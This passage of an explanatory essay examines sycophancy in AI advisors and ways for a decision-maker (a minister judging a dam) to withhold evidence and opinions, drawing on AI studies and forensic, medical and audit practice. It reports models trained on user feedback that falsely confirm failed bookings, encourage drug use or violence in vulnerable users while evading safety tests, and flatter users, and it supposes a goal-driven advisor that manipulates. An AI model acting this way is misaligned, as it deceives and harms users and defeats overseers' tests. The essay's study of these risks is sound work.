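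This makes calibration important, because the advisor has to know when its guesses are likely to be right. Suppose an advisor is right 95 percent of the time in a fifth of its conversations and 55 percent of the time in the rest. It is right 63 percent of the time overall and would lose heavily by acting on every guess. If it can recognize the conversations in the first group, it gains by speaking up only in those. But an advisor that is 90 percent sure of guesses that are right only 70 percent of the time will speak up and lose on average.

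The evidence on calibration is mixed. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in each political guess from 1 to 5, its F1 score was about 0.5 for the least confident guesses and above 0.8 for the most confident. An advisor would need confidence that tracks accuracy in this way to know when to keep quiet. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six frontier models misjudged authors' ages and were badly calibrated. The paper used only three texts, chosen because their style didn't fit the author's age, so it can't show how often such errors happen.

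Zaman and Garimella found similar errors in the ChatGPT histories. Llama 3.3 tended to classify technically skilled people as male, Western or young. It identified only half of the women as women and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. An advisor that guesses evidence in the same way would be most likely to err when a minister's report is unusual for someone in her position.

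## What training and everyday use show about AI systems adapting to users

In most of the persuasion experiments so far, researchers told the AI what to argue for. Everyday assistants usually have no such instruction, but they may still change their advice to fit the beliefs they infer the user has. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy. Training that rewards users' approval can cause sycophancy, and stored information about a user can make it worse.

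### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. The training repeated a simple loop:

1. The model talks to many simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
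3. Training makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks to more users.

The starting model had been through safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated bad news poorly. It also learned to endorse users' political views, however extreme, and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions they were considering.

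In those settings, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. In therapy-like chats, Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population, in which as few as 2 percent of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. Background descriptions suggested that those users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage behaviour such as drug use or violence in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It also targeted them when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

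Nobody told the model to look for vulnerable people, but if it can tell them apart from other users, it can get good ratings from both groups instead of losing ratings from one or the other by treating everyone alike.

Safety measures helped only partly. Mixing safety data into the training did little, even at 75 percent of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

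Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity couldn't distinguish the model that targeted 2 percent of users from the original. A test can't trigger the behaviour if its users lack the relevant cues, and the minister faces the same problem when she judges an advisor by other people's conversations. The model's stated reasoning was little help either, because when the researchers had it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

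The same training increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their set-ups is unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real people's judgments led models to mislead those people about whether answers were correct. A model has a chance to learn to target individuals when it is trained on ratings from users whose messages and memories are in its input. It has little chance to learn this from paid raters, because its input usually contains nothing about them.

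### Training on real reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that users attach to chatbot replies. Users attach one to only about 0.1 percent of replies, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict when they would. They then trained the chatbot to score well on this prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than a version trained without that reward. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and its tone became more "positive and bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, a model could learn to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

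This shows that real approval can make a model less helpful, but it doesn't show that the model learned to treat some users differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tend to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They often wait for the final answer instead of rating a clarifying question, so a reward model trained on their ratings favours long answers over questions. Training on such ratings could therefore discourage an advisor from asking what a decision-maker knows.

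In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed memory and other features. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

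OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this effect was broad. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is a reason to adapt the assistant to each user, which would give memory a larger role.

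Human feedback doesn't always favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between AI replies. In two, people chose the more agreeable reply about 10 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, the gap was only 1.5 points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

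The researchers also trained a small model with an AI judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement and had another AI write grading rules for each. The rule for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time after training with rules that promoted these values, and 36.9 percent of the time after training with rules that promoted their opposites.

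### Memory and profiles

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of memory with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts from Reddit in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint at any fault on the poster's part.

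This happened in 30 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's when the models had no information about the user. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. The conflicts didn't come from the students' own lives, so a profile would rarely have given the model a good reason to change its verdict.

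The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the increase. Without that instruction, the full conversations raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose more, by 25 points with the students' conversations, but it also rose by 15 points with artificial conversations that contained nothing about any user.

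A second test by Jain and colleagues comes closer to showing that a user model affects advice. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies, with and without a student's conversations as input. On average, the conversations made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics accurately, that student rated its explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale. The models hadn't been asked to persuade anyone or match the students' politics.

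Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test, sending 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users. They wrote each message to suit a particular user and to get the model to agree with a doubtful claim. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it failed to challenge something it should have challenged. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed when the models received other text before the message.

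| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then a long run of maths and science questions | +2.4 |
| A long conversation containing personal details, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
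| A long run of maths and science questions | −1.5 |

A profile matters mainly when it fits the person and comes just before the question. It increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was about 7 points whether the stakes were medium or high.

Memory can also mislead a model about what happened in earlier conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests of whether an assistant will confirm a memory that isn't in its records. For example, the minister might say that the assistant had already agreed the foundations were safe when it had not.

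### When personal details make a model disagree

Giving a model more information about a user doesn't always make it more compliant. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models questions with and without a randomly chosen description of the user's background and personality. An AI judge then compared each pair of replies, so a score of 50 percent means the description made no difference.

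On requests for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally supportive in 66 percent of pairs, but it more readily accepted the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent. Kelley and Riedl explain that the models used the user's traits to suggest a different diagnosis. In debates, by contrast, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70 percent of pairs. On factual questions, personal details didn't systematically increase sycophancy.

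Like Jain and colleagues, Kelley and Riedl used Reddit conflicts in which the person asking was at fault, but they found no consistent change in how the models assigned blame. Their user descriptions were random and came with no instruction to personalise, and their judge compared degrees of blame instead of looking for replies that assigned none. Their result supports the view that the instruction to personalise mattered in Jain and colleagues' study.

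Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend a position against ten rounds of objections. The model gave way significantly more often when the objections drew on the objector's supposed personal experience, but not as a result of being given the objector's background. A minister who argues from her own time as an engineer might therefore win an AI's agreement more easily than one who makes only general arguments.

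### How people respond to advisors that fit them

Users can give higher ratings to an AI that agrees with them even when one that disagrees affects their opinions more. In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 British participants each discussed a topic, such as taxes on the rich, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the AI a side and an extroverted or introverted manner.

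People rated an AI that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. The correlation between holding a view and trusting the AI that argued for it was 0.29 for supporters and 0.24 for critics. Matching personalities didn't help, and introverts rated the introverted AI lower than extroverts did. Yet participants' opinions moved further towards the AI's side when it disagreed with them. Part of that difference may be a statistical artefact, because people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a milder one the next time regardless.

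Training an advisor on ratings could therefore make it more likely to agree with the minister, while training it on changes of mind could make it more likely to argue with her.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested whether personal details make people rely more on advice. Each of 240 American investors ranked three real but anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, then ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own. It always had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it. For half of the participants, it also had their age, job, income, household and values, and had to connect every reply to a fact about their life. Separately, for half of the participants, it matched its style to their personality.

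| | No personal details | Personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (4 at most) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Judged the AI's ranking to be right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Personal details about doubled the odds that participants moved further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the participant's style had no reliable effect. People who got personalised arguments noticed more influence, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or its ranking as more correct. How people rate an advisor may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

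The extra movement is about a third of a standard deviation, much larger than the roughly 0.02 in the British persuasion experiment. Age and income may matter more when people choose an investment than when they form an opinion on public policy. The finding also depends on the measure, because personal details had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company.

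The companies had no correct ranking, so the experiment measures reliance rather than accuracy. But the researchers assigned the AI's ranking without looking at the participant's circumstances, which rules out the harmless explanation that people who moved towards it were, on average, moving towards a ranking that suited them better.

### Useful adaptation, agreement and persuasion

Outside such an experiment, advice that fits a person's situation is often better. An investor who needs her money in two years should hear more about risk than one who can wait thirty. A minister who trained as an engineer can skip the basics, and one whose constituency lies below the dam has good reason to ask about flooding first. Kelley and Riedl's results on personal advice suggest that knowing the person can also help a model question an assumption she hasn't noticed.

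An honest advisor should also change its estimate when the minister shows it her engineering report, but not when it learns what she hopes for. One could therefore test an advisor by changing her stated leaning and her report separately:

| Advisor | She leans in favour instead of against | Her report is unfavourable instead of favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Gives the same estimate | Gives a lower estimate |
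| Seeks her approval | Gives a higher estimate | Gives a lower estimate if it thinks the report has changed what she wants to hear |
| Seeks approval of the dam | Still recommends the dam, perhaps with less argument | Still recommends the dam, with stronger evidence or an attack on the report |

The studies of memory and profiles mostly resemble the middle column. They show that many models lean towards what a user seems to think, and that better information about the user can strengthen this tendency. None of them gave a model good evidence against a conclusion it had reason to favour, so they don't show models learning to neutralise such evidence. If a minister had an unfavourable report, a sycophantic advisor would probably agree with the minister, while one that wanted the dam built would probably push back.

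Training a model to win users' approval can also teach it to change their minds. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, simulated users wanted tickets that the model could not book. Admitting failure earned bad ratings, so the model tried to change the users' minds. If an advisor's reward depended on dams being approved, similar training might teach it which ministers to flatter and which to argue with, even without an explicit instruction to persuade. This is an extrapolation from simulated users.

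Plain agreement can also do harm, because the minister may count her own evidence twice. Suppose she must be 80 percent certain that the dam is sound before approving it. A favourable report raises her belief from 30 to 63 percent, so she should reject the dam. She then shows the report to an AI that echoes its verdict. If she treats the AI as an independent source that is right 80 percent of the time, her belief rises to 87 percent and she approves the dam. The AI has given her no new information, and it could not have echoed the report if she had withheld it until after hearing the advice.

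## Hiding evidence and opinions from an advisor: experiments and professional practice

An AI can't echo an opinion or explain away a report it doesn't know about. The minister could therefore keep both to herself, at least until the AI has answered. In the bank example, hiding a moderately reliable signal raised the depositor's payoff. Researchers have tested what changes when users withhold their views from language models, and forensic scientists, doctors and auditors routinely withhold information from one another.

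### Asking with and without an opinion

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open models 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question on its own, with a correct opinion from the user, or with an incorrect one. The table shows how often an opinion changed the answer, averaged over nine subjects.

| User's opinion | Model was right without it | Model was wrong without it |
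|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.5% of answers became wrong | 52.8% became right |
| Incorrect | 19.5% became wrong | 9.6% became right |

The models got 57 percent of the questions right when the user stated no opinion. At the rates in the table, a model with that accuracy would get about 77 percent right if the user stated a correct opinion and 50 percent if the user stated an incorrect one. Stating an opinion therefore makes the answer more accurate on average if the user is right more than about a quarter of the time.

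But a more accurate answer can be less useful to her. Suppose she has an answer in mind and wants to check it. If she keeps it to herself, the model gives the same answer 57 percent of the time when she is right, and when she is wrong, only if it happens to make the same mistake. If she states it, the model agrees 77 percent of the time when she is right and up to 50 percent of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement is much weaker evidence that she is right.

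Presenting a wrong opinion as shared by the user and the model ("we think") cut accuracy to 28 percent. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made little difference.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions as statements, beliefs and convictions with the same content. AI graders then scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while those to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

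The wording of a question can reveal which option a user prefers. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and tested each option in turn. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 percent of the time. The rate fell to 31 percent when the user first listed both names and rose to 71 percent for "Should I go with Luna?" At 71 percent, models were often approving both options. Adding "I've settled on Luna" to the first question raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

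A minister who asks "Should I approve the dam?" may therefore bias the answer toward yes. It is probably safer to ask how likely the dam is to be sound and what the best reasons are on each side, though Parikh tested only one-word answers about personal choices.

Users can also get less agreement without hiding anything. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14 percent from users who seemed open to it.

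### Giving the view to someone else

The minister could present her view as another person's instead of hiding it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models gave in less to "They believe" than to "I believe". *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting with a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8 percent. Dubois and colleagues found a much smaller effect from replacing "I believe" with "the user believes", which helped less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

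The effect of attributing a view to someone else depends on who that person is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models false claims about questions they could otherwise answer correctly. The models adopted a claim less often if it came from a neutral third party than if it came from the user, but far more often if it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. The minister could therefore make her problem worse by attributing her view to "an engineer I trust".

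Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which suggests that a tendency to please the user doesn't fully explain the models' answers. The models seem to give the user's opinion too much weight as evidence.

If so, a model that resists opinions may resist good evidence too. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and a credible source's 98 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 percent, although half of the suggestions were correct. The minister might pick a model like Opus 5 because it rarely adopts her suggestions, then find that it also disregards her engineering report.

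### Ignoring a view and not having it

Telling a model to disregard an opinion works less well than withholding it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote up 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over cleaning. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts, and only the order and the label "my side" changed. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model favoured the user on average, even when told to ignore which side was the user's or to imagine not knowing. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user.

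Christian and Mazor then gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had seen the two sides labelled only with random letters. This reduced the bias more than any instruction did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76 percent of the time when it didn't. A user who wants the uninformed verdict would therefore do better to get it directly from the copy.

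Dubois and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Using a statistical model, they estimated sycophancy at 1.13 with no countermeasure, 0.51 when they told the language model not to be sycophantic, and 0.16 when it turned the user's statement into a question before answering. The estimate fell to −0.55 when a second language model did the rewriting and the answering model saw only the question.

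Stored memory can undo this kind of care. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked models a related question and compared three commercial memory systems, which store short notes about earlier conversations. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy.

| What GPT-5.2 had from before | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
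|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 87.9% |
| The whole conversation | 89.7% | 87.9% |
| Notes from Zep | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 62.3% | 86.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 55.7% | 85.7% |

The moral questions had two options, so the last figure is barely better than guessing. The notes did more damage than the full conversation, and Bensal and colleagues think this is because they kept the user's belief but left out the assistant's objections. But when the stored belief was correct, models changed 72 to 87 percent of their wrong moral answers to right ones. The minister should turn memory off when she wants an independent opinion, but she may want it on for other work.

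### What forensic examiners learn, and when

A forensic examiner advises the police and the courts, who may have evidence of their own. The FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the US Justice Department's inspector general found circular reasoning in that case, and how this finding helped push the FBI's laboratory towards a fixed order of work.

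In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and records what it shows, and only then sees the suspect's print. Otherwise the print may influence what the examiner sees in a blurred mark. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of evidence. A handwriting expert, for example, examines the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. Experts never receive information that the task doesn't require, such as a confession. They receive the rest in stages, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

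There is good evidence that context changes examiners' judgements. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an early study in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17 percent of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These studies show the problem that sequential unmasking addresses but don't measure how many wrong identifications the procedure prevents.

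*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes William Thompson's model of how forensic decisions lead to true and false convictions. If irrelevant information makes examiners more willing to declare a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise sharply. Thompson was replying to the objection that context makes examiners more accurate. Double counting is also a problem, because if a confession influences the fingerprint result, a jury that hears about both will treat them as separate evidence.

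### Second opinions in medicine

In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and at others the software hides it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 38.6 percent of the time if the opinion was hidden and 33.0 percent if it was visible. Disagreements go to arbitration, so a second reader who defers to the first removes a check.

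| After arbitration | First opinion hidden | First opinion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found, out of all women screened | 0.88% | 0.86% |

The difference in cancers found could be due to chance. Some of the difference in recalls probably reflects differences between the centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the software hid their opinions, and the hiding couldn't have affected their own decisions. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study of screening without arbitration, in which hiding the first opinion raised the share of cancers found from 76 to 83 percent but also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

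A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that a first opinion can mislead. Elmore and colleagues, in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), had specialists read skin biopsies with and without another doctor's diagnosis. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), the earlier diagnosis drew specialists away from correct answers. This happened even to those who said earlier diagnoses didn't influence them at all. Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding the first opinion when the aim is an independent second opinion, though most of the specialists preferred to see it. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* notes that specialists usually do see the first opinion in everyday practice.

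### Unpredictable audits

Forensic examiners and doctors usually have no stake in the answer, so hiding information from them guards against unintentional bias. An auditor has to consider that the people supplying the accounts may be committing fraud and may know what auditors usually check.

Auditing standards partly encourage predictable checks. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) requires procedures that respond to the risks the auditor has identified, and a company may be able to guess those risks. The international fraud standard, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants published in 2025 as *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)*, therefore also requires some unpredictability in what auditors test, when they test it and how thoroughly. For example, an auditor might, without warning the company, examine an account that is normally too small to matter or visit a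 warehouse.

The same reasoning applies to random checks of an AI's claims. Of the three professions, auditing comes closest to dealing with a strategic advisor, but it has the least evidence here, since none of the studies described measured how much unpredictability reduces fraud or error.

### Opinions and facts

The minister can usually permanently hide her leaning from the AI. If her leaning rests on evidence, as the correct opinions in Seo and colleagues' experiment might, she can share that evidence without the opinion. She can also hide how much proof she requires by asking for a probability instead of a recommendation and applying her own threshold.

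Hiding facts from an honest advisor can make the advice worse. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, pathologists diagnosed 99 skin lesions first from slides alone and then with information about the patient. They agreed unanimously on 36 percent of the lesions the first time and 52 percent the second. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, but the result suggests that the patient information was useful.

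The loss can be total when two facts matter only in combination. Suppose the dam is sound only if its design suits the rock. The minister's report shows whether the rock is hard or soft, and the AI has the information about which kind the design suits. If hard and soft are equally likely in each case, neither the minister nor the AI alone can judge whether the dam is sound any better than a coin toss.

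She can still get the answer without revealing the report, by asking whether the design would be sound on hard rock and whether it would be sound on soft rock. A biased AI would then have to answer without knowing which case is real. But the number of cases doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so five facts would take 32 answers.

For a complicated report, it is more practical to hide the facts only until the AI has given a first answer. The AI can then tailor only what it says afterwards to the report. Waiting may do little harm when the advisor is biased, because in Chen's cheap-talk model a biased advisor usually has no reason to believe what the decision-maker tells it.

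### How hidden information gets out

A person may reveal a view without stating it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o guessed people's politics better than chance even from debates about religion, science or health, with F1 scores of 0.74, 0.70 and 0.69. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 4.1 Mini could describe the politics of 71 percent of students at least somewhat accurately after two weeks of ordinary conversations. Political leanings, however, are easier to infer than the contents of a report.

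Removing the sensitive parts of a document is also unreliable. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore a person's race and gender, it sometimes sent a redacted prompt to a copy of itself, but a third of those prompts still contained "he" or "she". In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, removing the names from the reports didn't disguise which ones were second opinions, because those reports discussed the first ones. The English mammogram readers could find the hidden opinion in the paper notes, though they rarely had time to look.

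An AI can also learn from what a minister doesn't show it. Suppose half of all ministers have an engineering report of the kind in the dam example, and they show the AI only the favourable ones. When a minister shows it nothing, the chance that she holds an unfavourable report is 38 percent, compared with 31 percent if ministers never showed their reports. If every minister has a report, the AI can be certain that a minister who shows it nothing has an unfavourable one. A minister who wants to hide bad reports therefore has to routinely hide good ones as well.

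Her staff must do the same. If ten people know about the report and each has a 5 percent chance of mentioning it to a shared assistant, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent. With twenty people it is 64 percent. One of them might ask the assistant to summarise the report without knowing that this matters.

### One sequence, worked through

The minister could combine these practices as follows:

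1. She reads the unfavourable report and writes down her own estimate, which is just under 10 percent that the dam is sound.
2. An aide who hasn't seen the report opens a new conversation, with memory off and no access to her files. The aide asks how likely the dam is to be sound and for the best reasons on each side.
3. The AI answers 60 percent and gives its reasons. The aide saves the answer before anyone tells the AI more.
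4. She compares the answer with the report. If the AI also started from 30 percent, its evidence multiplied the odds by 3.5. Applying this to her own odds of 3 to 28 gives 27 percent, so she rejects the dam.

Because she withheld the report, she knows the AI's answer doesn't already include it, so she isn't counting it twice. The sum will still be wrong if the AI and the report share evidence, such as data from the same boreholes, so she needs to compare their reasons as well as their numbers.

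She can then show the AI the report and ask what it would change. If it finds a mistake, she can have an engineer check that specific point. She can compare the AI's new answer with its saved first answer to see how much it has changed.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, especially for an advisor that wants a particular decision:

| Step | Evidence in favour | Tests against an advisor with a goal |
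|---|---|---|
| Record an estimate | Context changes examiners' judgements, and specialists don't notice its influence on them | In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 42% of people who talked to the AI gave up correct answers they had already recorded |
| Ask neutrally, with memory off | Seo and colleagues, Dubois and colleagues, Parikh and Bensal and colleagues | None |
| Get the answer before disclosing | The mammogram and skin biopsy studies | None |
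| Compare it with the withheld evidence | Arithmetic only | None |

Recording an estimate lets the minister see that she has changed her mind, but may not stop an AI from changing it. The fourth step also treats the AI's 60 percent as an honest estimate, which she can't do if the AI's goal is to get the dam built. The ordinary "approve" message would still fail to persuade her, but an AI that expected her to have a hidden report could send a stronger message. The AI could also keep its first answer vague, press her to say what she has read, and save its best arguments until she does.

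Extending the bank experiment proposed earlier could test this. The AI would know that participants had private news and could ask for it. One group could answer at any time, while the other could reveal the news only after the AI had given its advice. Letting the AI send a second message to half of each group would show whether people lose the benefit of hiding their news once they reveal it.
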